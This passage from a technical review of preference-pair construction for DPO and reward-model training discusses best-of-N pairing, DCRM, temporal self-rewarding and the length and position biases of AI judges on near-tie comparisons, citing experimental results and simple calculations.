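They then chose pairs by where the responses fell in the distribution of scores. For each prompt, they calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores and picked seven responses: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. In most cases the best pairing was $\mu+2\sigma$ against $\mu-2\sigma$. The table shows the length-adjusted win rates, in percent, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt.

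| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

The win rate is fairly flat when the rejected response is average or moderately poor, and it drops when the rejected response is among the best or the worst. Pairing two of the best responses gave the worst result, although it still improved on the untrained model. This supports the claim that a model learns little from close pairs. But the gap doesn't have to be as wide as possible, because rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting a poor one.

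The drop at the other end is harder to explain. In a normal distribution, the lowest of 400 scores is about $3\sigma$ below the mean, only one standard deviation below the $\mu-2\sigma$ response, yet using the lowest-scoring response lowered results by 7 to 11 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since pairs of extremes had the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked. They also argue mathematically that the reward gap grows with $N$, and that a large gap saturates the logistic function and weakens the training signal. That argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but the loss depends instead on the policy margin, which starts at zero for every pair.

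Random judge errors can't explain the decline either, because in the formula above the true gap keeps growing with $N$. The problem seems to be the lowest-scoring response, since replacing the highest-scoring one changed much less. One possible reason is that the worst of 400 samples is often abnormal, such as an answer that breaks off or switches language. The policy can learn to recognize such a response by these oddities without learning anything about the mistakes it ordinarily makes. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

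In practice, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the rejected response from only five random samples and the chosen one from all $N$. They use the lowest of five to approximate $\mu-2\sigma$, though in a normal distribution it averages only $1.2\sigma$ below the mean. Judging by the table, this difference should matter little. With this rule, all four models improved as $N$ rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop at the end for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The benefit looks smaller when compared with other work. Among their runs that used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, the best reached 49.1% with 400 samples, while an earlier published DPO run had reached 48.2% with five.

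The rule may also help less late in training. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the judge's errors have one of 1, the response the judge scores highest out of 400 is truly only 0.18 better than average. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason, which applies even when the reward is exact. In its simplified model, a response is a single number, its reward falls with the squared distance from a target, and the policy is a normal distribution. The paper compares pairs of two random samples with pairs made of the best of $K$ samples and a random one. When the policy is far from the target, the best-of-$K$ pairs carry more Fisher information about the policy's parameters. When it is close, they carry at least a quarter less than random pairs, because the best responses are then near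 the policy's average and give little information about which way to move the policy.

In their experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replacing UltraFeedback's chosen responses with the model's own best samples produced a model with a 52.7% win rate against one trained on the original data. A second round of replacement and training produced a model that won 52.1% of comparisons with the first-round model.

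### Wider margins and weaker links

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs if the judge never makes a mistake. In the simplest case, the chosen response is the best of $N$ and the rejected one is a separate random sample. The ideal score for a response is then the logarithm of how much more often it appears as the best of $N$ than as a random sample. If no single response is very common, this comes to

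$$r(y)\approx (N-1)\log F(y)+\text{constant}$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the policy's responses that $y$ beats. With an $N$ of 2, a response at the 90th percentile scores 0.59 higher than one at the 50th. With an $N$ of 16, it scores 8.8 higher. Larger differences are easier to learn, because small estimation errors no longer reverse the order.

The formula depends only on a response's rank. If all the responses were almost equally good and the judge could still order them perfectly, the reward model would learn differences as large as if the responses varied greatly in quality. A reward model trained on best-of-$N$ data can therefore show a wide margin between near-tied responses.

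The drawback of a larger $N$ is that the data contains fewer kinds of comparison. Suppose a policy has five possible responses, ranked A to E. With a large $N$, almost every best-versus-worst pair compares A with E, so the data provides no direct evidence about whether B is better than C. Pukdee and colleagues measure this problem with a ratio they call connectivity. For the two candidate reward models that the training pairs distinguish least well, it is their disagreement on the training pairs divided by their disagreement on the test pairs. If connectivity is close to zero, two models can agree on nearly all the training data and still disagree on the test pairs. As $N$ increases, margins grow in proportion to it, but connectivity can shrink exponentially.

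The paper therefore recommends a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when they are plentiful. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, an $N$ of 2 gave up to 10 points higher accuracy than an $N$ of 8. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses to UltraFeedback prompts, a larger $N$ helped when there were few pairs, made little difference when there were many, and never hurt. Using 2,048 pairs with an $N$ of 16 gave the same accuracy as using 8,192 pairs with an $N$ of 2, but required twice as many sampled responses.

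This theory probably doesn't explain why the Llama and Mistral policies got worse with more samples. Moving the rejected response from the lowest score to $\mu-2\sigma$ raised the win rate by 7 points or more, even though it still compares two narrow bands of responses. The theory also covers only reward models, and it assumes the judge makes none of the errors that make near ties a problem.

Pukdee and colleagues found that the learned score difference between two responses grows faster with $N$ when more of the policy's samples rank between them. They tested this by making responses in chosen score ranges more or less common before forming the pairs. For safety data, adding low-scoring responses raised the reward model's accuracy, and adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. Adding high-scoring responses also lowered accuracy for mathematical word problems. As a policy improves,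 its samples shift towards higher scores in much the same way, so these tests give some support to mixing in weaker responses late in training.

### Choosing pairs by reward difference and distance

A pair with a wide quality gap can also differ in tone, layout or length, and DPO trains on those differences too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that compares the reward difference with the total difference between the responses:

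$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)-0.5}{e+p+1}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses, and $e$ is their edit distance, the fewest tokens you must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. Finally, $p$ is the absolute difference between the responses' log-probabilities under the reference model.

In the ferry example, a judge with a timetable would give the correct 17:40 answer a much higher score than the 18:40 one. The two answers differ by only a token or so, so the pair would have a very high DCRM, and training on it would teach the policy almost nothing except the right time. A judge without a timetable gives both the same score, so the DCRM is zero. The measure also partly protects against length bias. The edit distance can't be smaller than the difference in length, so a response that gains its margin by being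 300 tokens longer adds at least 300 to the denominator.

Huang and Goyal sampled five responses per prompt and trained on the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the best and worst responses. This raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% when the model trained on its own responses, and from 19.4% to 21.7% when it trained on responses from Mistral-7B. The selected pairs had smaller reward differences than the best-versus-worst pairs, which is further evidence that the pair with the widest reward gap isn't always the best one to train on.

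Without the reward difference, the measure selected only the most similar pairs. LLaMA-2-7B trained on those pairs scored only 14.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 22.4% using the full measure and 12.6% before training. The case for including edit distance is weaker. Without it, the same model scored 24.0% on AlpacaEval, though it did slightly worse on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

When the pairs came from LLaMA-2-7B's own responses, selecting them by DCRM left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, at 22.4%. Huang and Goyal suspect that these responses were already too similar for selection to make much difference. Responses are also expected to be this similar late in training. A better selection rule can only choose among the sampled responses, so it can't produce a quality gap if they are all about equally good.

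### Rejected responses from an earlier model

Using a second source of responses can widen the quality gap within pairs. Suppose again that the current policy's responses vary in quality with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that an older version of the policy has the same spread but is worse by 1 on average. If a developer pairs one random response from each and labels the current policy's response as chosen, the average true gap is 1 and the label is right 99.8% of the time. Best-versus-worst pairing within the current policy gave a gap of 0.2 and 27% wrong labels, even with 16 samples and a judge.

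*Temporal Self-Rewarding*, the method that Wang and colleagues designed after measuring the ninefold fall in score differences, is based on this idea but keeps the judge. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy and the initial model each write seven responses to every prompt, and the current policy scores all fourteen.
2. The chosen response is the current policy's highest-scoring one. The rejected response is the initial model's lowest-scoring one, unless the current policy has written something that scores as low or lower.
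3. DPO trains a copy of the current policy on these pairs. The result is a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more responses, which the current policy scores. If the best of them beats the chosen response, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current policy on the updated pairs, which gives the policy for the next round.

Each round of this method contains two DPO runs, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of it with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding to keep the number of training runs equal. But the new method samples 21 responses per prompt in each round instead of 7, so it uses 50% more responses over the whole experiment. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, in percent, for the best round of each method.

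| Model | Ordinary, raw | Temporal, raw | Ordinary, length-adjusted | Temporal, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 3.4 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B | 19.69 | 29.44 | 19.9 | 27.9 |
| Llama 70B | 32.9 | 33.7 | 35.6 | 38.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 18.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 35.2 | 25.5 | 30.6 |

The method did at least as well in every case, with gains ranging from almost nothing to 18 points. It also beat ordinary self-rewarding when an outside judge did the scoring, so the gain doesn't depend on the policy judging itself.

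Most of the improvement comes from the old rejected responses. After four rounds with Llama 8B, the length-adjusted win rate was 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding, 25.7% for a version without the future model, and 27.9% for the full method.

Keeping the chosen responses fixed instead did not work. The paper also reports results for SPIN, which always treats the dataset's own answer as chosen and the current policy's response as rejected. After four rounds the model had improved only from 8.7% to 8.9%. Using the lowest-scoring of several responses as the rejected one raised this only to 9.8%. As the policy improves, its responses may match or surpass the fixed answers, which makes the labels unreliable or wrong. With an old rejected response, by contrast, the gap between it and the chosen response widens as the policy improves.

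### Pairs that need no judge

If the two sources differ enough in strength, a developer doesn't need a judge. Geng and colleagues (2025) propose such pairs under the name "delta learning hypothesis", taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected response from a weaker one. The Olmo 3 developers followed similar reasoning when they made their rejected responses worse.

Huang and Goyal tested two sources that were fairly close in strength, pairing responses from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B and always labelling Gemma's as the winner. LLaMA-3.2-1B's length-adjusted win rate fell from 14.2% before training to 10.3%. When a reward model labelled the same pairs, it rose to 20.0%.

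The reward model preferred Gemma's response in about 70% of the pairs, so its labels differed from the source-based labels in only about 30% of them. But the source-based labels always favour Gemma, so their errors do too. Gemma's responses had consistent stylistic differences from Mistral's, including more emojis, and the trained models picked these up. When some labels favour Mistral, they limit the margin in favour of Gemma's style. Without them, the policy can keep lowering its loss just by learning to recognize Gemma's responses.

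This is a poor test of delta learning, because the two models were too evenly matched. If the quality of each model's responses is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a 70% win rate means that Gemma's average is about 0.7 standard deviations higher. With a lead of three standard deviations, the stronger model would write the better response 98% of the time. Wrong labels would then be rare, but every difference in style between the two models would still correlate with the label.

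### What old and outside responses cost

A wide gap between two responses may also reflect distinctions the policy has already learned. DPO doesn't account for this if each round uses the latest policy as its reference, because the margins restart at zero. A distinction the policy learned two rounds ago then gets the same weight as one it has yet to learn.

Kim and colleagues show that in an idealized policy, where each response has its own independent probability, a DPO step changes the relative preference for a response only if that response appears in a pair. Pairs made up of another model's mistakes therefore don't directly correct the policy's own mistakes. In real language models, training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones, but this is a less direct correction than training on the mistakes the policy makes now.

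Huang and Goyal compared several sources of responses to the same set of prompts, using a reward model to choose the winner in every case. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates in percent.

| Source of the responses | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| The policy itself | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5 | 19.4 |
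| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | 14.1 | 20.0 |

The policy's own responses were clearly best for LLaMA-2-7B. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, Gemma's responses did slightly better on this benchmark but worse on Arena-Hard. The last row understates how well mixed sources can perform, because its pairs were drawn from one response per model, while the other rows used the best and worst of five responses. When DCRM was used to select pairs from five responses per model, LLaMA-3.2-1B reached 24.5% with mixed sources, about the same as with its own responses. The comparison also does not contradict the earlier result in which adding GPT-4o's responses helped Llama 3.1 8B, since the pairs in that result could still include the policy's own responses.

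The four-round test with old rejected responses comes closest to directly checking whether they go stale. The table compares it with ordinary self-rewarding for Llama 8B.

| Measure and method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted, ordinary | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted, old rejected responses | 14.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
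| Arena-Hard, ordinary | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 |
| Arena-Hard, old rejected responses | 8.1 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 13.4 |

On AlpacaEval, the lead grew to 7.2 points in the third round and then fell to 5.8, as one would expect if the initial model's mistakes were becoming less useful. On Arena-Hard, the lead was largest in the last round. Four rounds are too few to settle the question. The policy was also still far from strong, so the initial model's mistakes may have stayed relevant for longer than they would for a late-stage policy.

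Another possible drawback of old rejected responses is that they train the policy to move further in the direction it has taken since the start, whether or not that direction is an improvement. If earlier rounds made responses longer, the chosen responses will be longer than the initial model's, and the next round will reward length again. The full method's AlpacaEval answers ended up 56% longer than the initial model's, compared with 42% for ordinary self-rewarding. The length-adjusted win rate partly corrects for length, and the longer answers may also be better.

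A developer could limit both drawbacks by taking rejected responses from a more recent round once the policy no longer produces anything as bad as the old ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding* does the reverse, using the initial model's response exactly when it scores lower than everything the current policy has written. As the policy improves, more of the rejected responses will therefore be ones the policy would no longer give.

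## Are a judge's errors on near ties random or one-directional?

Repeated verdicts, soft labels and corrected losses can all handle a judge's random errors, because mistakes in favour of one kind of response offset mistakes in favour of another. They do poorly if the judge consistently favours one kind of response. Training on close pairs also requires errors that cancel out, and margin filtering can keep the labels that a bias produced. Of the five proposals, only pairing responses of clearly different quality helps against both random and one-directional errors. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how judges decide near ties in practice.

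### A judge with a length bonus

Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model but adds a bonus $b$ to the longer response's score. If the better response leads by a quality gap $d$, the judge picks it with probability $\sigma(d-b)$ when it is shorter and $\sigma(d+b)$ when it is longer. The table shows how often the judge picks the better response when $b = 1$.

| Quality gap | No bonus | Worse response is longer | Better response is longer |
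|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 31% | 77% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 95% |

The bias is the same size in every row, but it makes the judge pick the worse response most of the time only if the quality gap is smaller than 1. On clear pairs it makes mistakes more common, though most labels are still right. So if quality gaps shrink during training and the judge stays the same, its bias will determine more of the labels.

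Taking the majority of three independent verdicts lowers accuracy on near ties when the worse response is longer. At a gap of 0.2, the majority is right 23% of the time, compared with 31% for a single verdict. At a gap of 2, taking the majority raises accuracy from 73% to 82%.

Correcting for a flip rate doesn't solve the problem either. At a gap of 0.2, 69% of labels are wrong when the worse response is longer and 23% are wrong when the better one is longer, for an average of 46%. If a developer sets rDPO's flip rate to 46%, training raises the margin in favour of the longer response without limit, because longer responses win more than 54% of the labels in both groups. To apply the two rates separately, the developer would need to know which response was better, which is the information the labels were meant to provide.

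### When people call a tie

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve AI judges on 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When the annotator called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. The share was 69.5% for overall quality alone, and it ranged across languages from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The test used verdicts from both orders of each pair, so a preference for one position shouldn't explain the result.

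If all these pairs were true ties, 68.7% would correspond to a length bonus of about 0.8. The same percentage would result if length decided 37% of the verdicts and a coin toss decided the rest. The share decided by length would be 7% for Yoruba and 59% for Spanish.

Some of that lean may reflect real quality. Each pair was labelled by only one annotator, who may have missed a small advantage in a pair marked as a tie. The annotators also favoured the longer response in 60.2% of all comparisons, compared with 64.9% for the judges. In Hindi, they did so 77% of the time, slightly more often than the judges. The data aren't enough to tell whether the longer Hindi responses were better or people share the bias.

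The judges' lean toward longer responses depended on how much the lengths differed. On overall quality, judges favoured the longer response 9.1 percentage points more often than annotators did when it was at least twice as long, but 0.2 points less often when the lengths differed by under 25%. This supports the length limits in recent training recipes, although a response twice as long usually also says more. It also suggests that the 68.7% may be too high for late training, because two samples from one policy will usually be closer in length than these pairs, which came from five different models whose average lengths in Norwegian ranged from 137 to 395 words.

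The judges also made the same mistakes. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five most accurate judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator gave a different one. In 57% of those cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. These cases make up roughly a tenth of the pairs that annotators called ties. If five judges never declared a tie and picked every winner by coin toss, they would all agree on only 6% of those pairs. Chance therefore doesn't explain the agreement, though the judges may sometimes have seen a real difference that the annotator missed.

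An older experiment by Zheng and colleagues separates length from content. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two. Length alone can sway a judge, but the effect already varied widely between judges in 2023.

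*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found a much weaker preference for longer responses in a larger test, where the longer response won 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons. That figure includes pairs with every size of quality gap. A bonus for length changes few winners when one response is clearly better, so the preference could still be stronger on near ties. The test had no human verdicts on the same pairs.

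### Order effects near a tie

Early evidence that judges' errors on near ties lean in one direction came from the order of the responses. In the 2023 MT-Bench test on pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of pairs and whichever came second in none. The figures were 50% and 1% for GPT-3.5, and 30% and 5% for GPT-4. If these inconsistent verdicts had been random, they would have favoured the two positions about equally.

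When the experimenters renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 11% of pairs and the second in 29%, so it had been influenced by the name "Assistant A" as well as by position.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) measured how order effects change with the quality gap. Six judges compared pairs of texts in both orders, using 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and 200 student essays with human grades. The table shows what percentage of the time each judge kept its verdict on the closest and the farthest quarter of pairs, and what percentage of its changed verdicts favoured the text shown first.

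| Judge | Reading, closest | Reading, farthest | Reading, changes favouring first | Essays, closest | Essays, farthest | Essays, changes favouring first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72 | 90 | 61 | 74 | 85 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66 | 96 | 97 | 62 | 84 | 3 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70 | 92 | 89 | 65 | 94 | 2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73 | 97 | 89 | 77 | 94 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9 | 46 | 100 | 19 | 53 | 100 |
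| Gemma-3-12B | 57 | 96 | 99 | 78 | 95 | 86 |

Every judge was less consistent on close pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that this is expected noise, since the Bradley-Terry model gives the two outcomes of a close pair almost equal probability. But such noise would favour each position about equally, and only GPT-5.4-nano on the reading task came close to an even split.

A short calculation shows why the direction of the changes is so informative. Suppose a judge adds a bonus $a$ to whichever text it reads first, and its random errors in the two orders are independent. The odds that a changed verdict favours the first position are then

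$$\frac{\sigma(a+d)\,\sigma(a-d)}{\sigma(-a-d)\,\sigma(-a+d)}=e^{2a}$$

The quality gap $d$ cancels out, so although close pairs produce more changed verdicts, the way those verdicts lean depends only on the bonus. For GPT-5.4-mini, the bonus is about 1.7 on the reading task and −1.7 on the essays.

It isn't unusual for a judge's position bias to reverse between tasks, so a developer who measures it on one task can't assume it will favor the same position on another. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini picked whichever response came first in 22.1% of comparisons and whichever came second in 6.7%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on machine-written summaries, 273 of GPT-4o-mini's 329 order-dependent verdicts went to the second position and only 27 to the first. Claude-Haiku-4.5 favored the second position even more strongly, with 794 of 908 verdicts to one for the first, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash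 split 68 to 38.

Across all twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE*, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. The judges picked whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. In the remaining 16%, the verdict changed between a winner and a tie. Stronger judges were more consistent. Gemini-2.5-Pro kept 86.8% of its verdicts and hardly favored either position.

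### Answers from a single model

Those pairs came from different models or from schoolbooks and students, whereas a late training round compares samples from one policy. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, came closer to that situation. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions in two ways, once from six models of very different ability and once from Gemini-2.5-Flash alone. Each judge compared every pair in both orders. The share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose from 7.2% to 25.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and from 14.3% to 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. (The paper's abstract says that both fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, which fits only Gemini.)

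The closeness of the answers seems to matter more than Gemini's writing style. When Qwen3-235B wrote all six answers instead, one judge's inconsistency barely changed, from 38.8% to 38.6%. People were also inconsistent more often on the single-model answers (33.2% of verdicts) than on the mixed ones (14.5%). However, a different annotator judged each order, so the human figures include disagreement between people as well as any effect of order.

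Inconsistency between the two response orders doesn't show whether a judge's errors are directional, because a judge that answers at random will also contradict itself. The consistency rate expected by chance also isn't fixed at 50% when a judge may call ties (*mimeo*, 2026). A judge that ignored the responses, declared a tie 80% of the time and split the rest evenly between the two responses would be consistent on 66% of pairs.

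A judge's verdict also depends on whether it compares two answers or scores each separately. On the single-model answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro's pairwise verdicts matched the order of its own separate scores only 33% of the time, compared with 69% on the mixed answers. Equal scores probably explain part of this, but two developers using the same judge could still train on quite different labels, depending on the format they choose.

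### Repeated verdicts and circular preferences

Separating random error from an order effect requires repeating the question in the same order as well as in the other one. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) made this comparison for models answering multiple-choice questions. Only one model, gpt-6-luna, changed its answers clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated unchanged. Some of what looks like position bias may therefore be randomness. Randomness can't explain why GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts almost all changed towards the same side, but it could explain much of the inconsistency that Feng and colleagues found.

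A judge can also show no position bias on average but be biased on individual questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the first response on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with no overall lean, but the paper reports significant position bias on 24 of the 29. If such biases favour the first response on some questions and the second on others, and favour no particular kind of response, they act as random label noise in training.

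Circular preferences are another sign of random error. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't be following a single ranking. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare all pairs among four responses and found at least one such cycle in 5 to 9% of cases (5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2). Random verdicts on all six pairs would produce at least one cycle 62.5% of the time, so most of the judges' verdicts fitted a consistent order.

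A judge can rank responses consistently and still be wrong. One that ranked purely by length would never produce a cycle, so Liu and colleagues treat cycles as a measure of random error only. Even that interpretation depends on their noise model, because cycles could also be systematic. Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria from pair to pair. A judge that compared A and B on accuracy, B and C on tone, and C and A on length could give the same circular verdicts every time. When Feng and colleagues had each judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, inconsistency between presentation orders fell by 16.1% and violations of a single ranking fell by 11.0%, so shifting criteria seem to cause some of the errors.

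The number of cycles also depends on how readily a judge calls ties. With one prompt, Liu and colleagues' main judge was 85.7% accurate and produced cycles in 6.7% of cases. With a more cautious prompt, accuracy fell to 76.8% and cycles to 2.3%, because a judge that decides fewer pairs has fewer chances to produce a cycle. When Brocai and Becker counted order-dependent verdicts as ties, strict cycles rounded to 0.0% of triples for every judge on both tasks.

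Removing contradictory verdicts helps a little. Liu and colleagues look for a ranking that conflicts with few of the verdicts, drop those that do conflict, and train the policy on the rest by reinforcement learning. Over five runs, Qwen3-14B averaged 52.9 on Arena-Hard with this method and 51.6 with ordinary win rates, each with a standard deviation of about 1. The method can't remove a length bias, because verdicts based on length are all consistent with a single ranking.

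### What swapping the order can and cannot remove

Shuffling the order of the responses turns position bias into random label noise, which still makes the labels less informative. With a position bonus of 3, the better response wins 51% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and 63% at a gap of 2, compared with 55% and 88% without the bonus.

Asking in both orders and keeping only the pairs with matching verdicts works better. Each response gets the position bonus once, so the bonus cancels. If the random errors in the two orders are independent, the share of correct labels among the pairs that remain is

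$$\sigma(2d)$$

which is 60% at a gap of 0.2, however large the position bonus. The price is that a strong position bonus leaves few pairs.

A length bonus goes to the same response in both orders, so it doesn't cancel. When the worse response is longer, the share of correct labels becomes

$$\sigma\big(2(d-b)\big)$$

With a $b$ of 1 and a gap of 0.2, 17% of the labels that survive the order check are right, compared with 31% of single verdicts. At an exact tie, the longer response wins 73% of single verdicts and 88% of those that survive the check. The check can therefore concentrate length bias in the near ties it keeps. At a gap of 2, however, it raises accuracy from 73% to 88%, even though the bonus favors the worse response.

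The same arithmetic applies to a preference for a confident tone, tidy formatting or any other trait that moves with the response. It also applies to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses or those of related models. *PRIMEAPE* found self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points, relative to annotators and unrelated judges, in nine of twelve combinations of judge and related model. But GPT-4o-mini, which favoured its own responses by 10 points, disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.

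A judge's preference for one policy can't decide between two responses from that policy. A related preference, based on how predictable the judge finds each text, still could. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking self-preference to this predictability, which can differ between two samples from the same policy. The review also notes that a judge may favour its own model family partly because those responses are better, so a raw difference in win rates overstates the bias. This matters most when developers mix in responses from an outside model that is also the judge.

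Scoring each response separately avoids bias from the order of the responses but introduces bias from the order of the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges favour certain positions in the list of scores, and that the favoured position differs between models. Averaging over balanced arrangements of the list removes this bias. Doing so improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for the judges with the strongest bias, and the other four were inconclusive. Because the bias affects the scores of both responses, much of it may cancel in the judge margin.

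### The missing measurement

None of these tests measures how often bias decides near-tie verdicts in a real training round. *PRIMEAPE* comes closest, with length deciding the equivalent of 37% of verdicts on pairs that humans rated as ties. The true share could be lower in late training, where lengths differ less and some apparent ties involve real differences. It could also be higher, because the 37% leaves out preferences unrelated to length, such as tone and formatting. It also leaves out cases where the judge declined to name a winner, which many training procedures don't allow.

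A developer could measure how much of a judge's error is random and how much is one-directional on pairs from a late round. The developer would first need several annotators or an answer key to identify the near ties. Repeating each question with the responses in the same order would then show how much the judge's verdicts vary at random, and swapping the order would show the effect of position. To test for other biases, the developer could pad or restyle one response without changing its content, as Zheng and colleagues did with their lists, and count how often the verdict changes. The results would apply only to that judge and that kind of task, since even the direction of a bias can differ between tasks.

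## Do close pairs help or hurt when the number of pairs is equal?

A judge's errors on near ties should affect training whether they are random or one-directional. An experimenter can measure the effect by training one policy on close pairs and another on clear pairs, then comparing the two. Developers who discard close pairs expect clear pairs to produce the better policy, and those who seek out close pairs expect the opposite. Both groups have supporting results, because most experiments changed several things at once.

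### What changes along with the margin

Suppose a developer has two responses to each of 100 prompts. On 60 easy prompts both responses score 9, and on 40 hard prompts they score 8 and 5. A minimum margin of 2 removes every easy prompt. A policy trained on the remaining pairs gets 40% as many updates in one pass, no easy prompts, and rejected responses that score much lower on average. If it does better than a policy trained on all the pairs, any of these differences could be the reason. If some responses come from an outside model, the threshold can also change how often the preferred response is from that model.

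In a typical result, from *Less is More*, training on a tenth of UltraFeedback, chosen for wide margins, gave AlpacaEval 2.0 scores 3 to 8 points higher than training on all of it. This saves computing time, but, as with the filter by Diwan and colleagues, some of the gain may come from training on less data. Dataset size also matters. In the simulation in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the advantage of wider gaps shrank as the amount of data grew.

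Using equal numbers of pairs removes one of these differences. It also changes the question slightly, from whether to delete close pairs to which pairs are most useful for training when their number is fixed.

### Moderate margins in AIR

*AIR* compares pairs with different score gaps at equal dataset size. The researchers collected eight responses to each prompt, four from the policy (an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) and four from a pool of other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response separately from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO for one pass on pairs 1 point apart, 2 or 3 points apart, or at least 4 points apart. The table shows by how many points training on pairs 2 or 3 points apart beat training on each of the other two groups.

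| Benchmark | Lead over a margin of 1 | Lead over a margin of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all benchmarks | 1.29 | 5.42 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.35 | 7.42 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.2 | 11.8 |

The pairs with the widest margins did worst, 4.1 points behind pairs with a margin of 1. Moderate margins also did best when Qwen2.5-72B did the scoring. The small lead of moderate margins over a margin of 1 could be chance, and the test had no group of exact ties.

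A second test kept the mix of margins the same and varied the score of the chosen response. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher on average than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Absolute quality therefore mattered more than the margin, and the margin test did not control for it. A rejected response at least 4 points behind the chosen one can't score above 5, while 15 of the 17 models that supplied responses averaged between 6.1 and 7.2. Phi-3-mini, a small model, averaged 3.6, so it probably wrote many of the rejected responses in the widest pairs. Training on those pairs can teach a policy to avoid Phi-3-mini's failures without improving the policy's own answers.

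A third test shows how much the source of the chosen response matters. When each pair had one response from the policy and one from another model, and the scores decided which was chosen, the policy averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks. When the chosen response always came from the policy, the average was 23.4. When it always came from another model, the average was 15.9, slightly below the 16.9 before DPO. A threshold that changes how often the chosen response comes from the policy could easily produce a difference of a point or two.

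*AIR* also adds its rules one at a time, with 14,000 pairs at every step. Requiring a moderate margin raised the average score from 42.15 to 42.60, and requiring a high-scoring chosen response raised it to 43.96.

### Prompts on which scores vary little

Another finding in *AIR* seems to favor near ties, which would contradict the preference for moderate margins. *AIR* collected a total of five responses to each prompt from different models and calculated the variance of their scores. Prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less gave the best training data, which the paper attributes to fine distinctions being more valuable than obvious errors.

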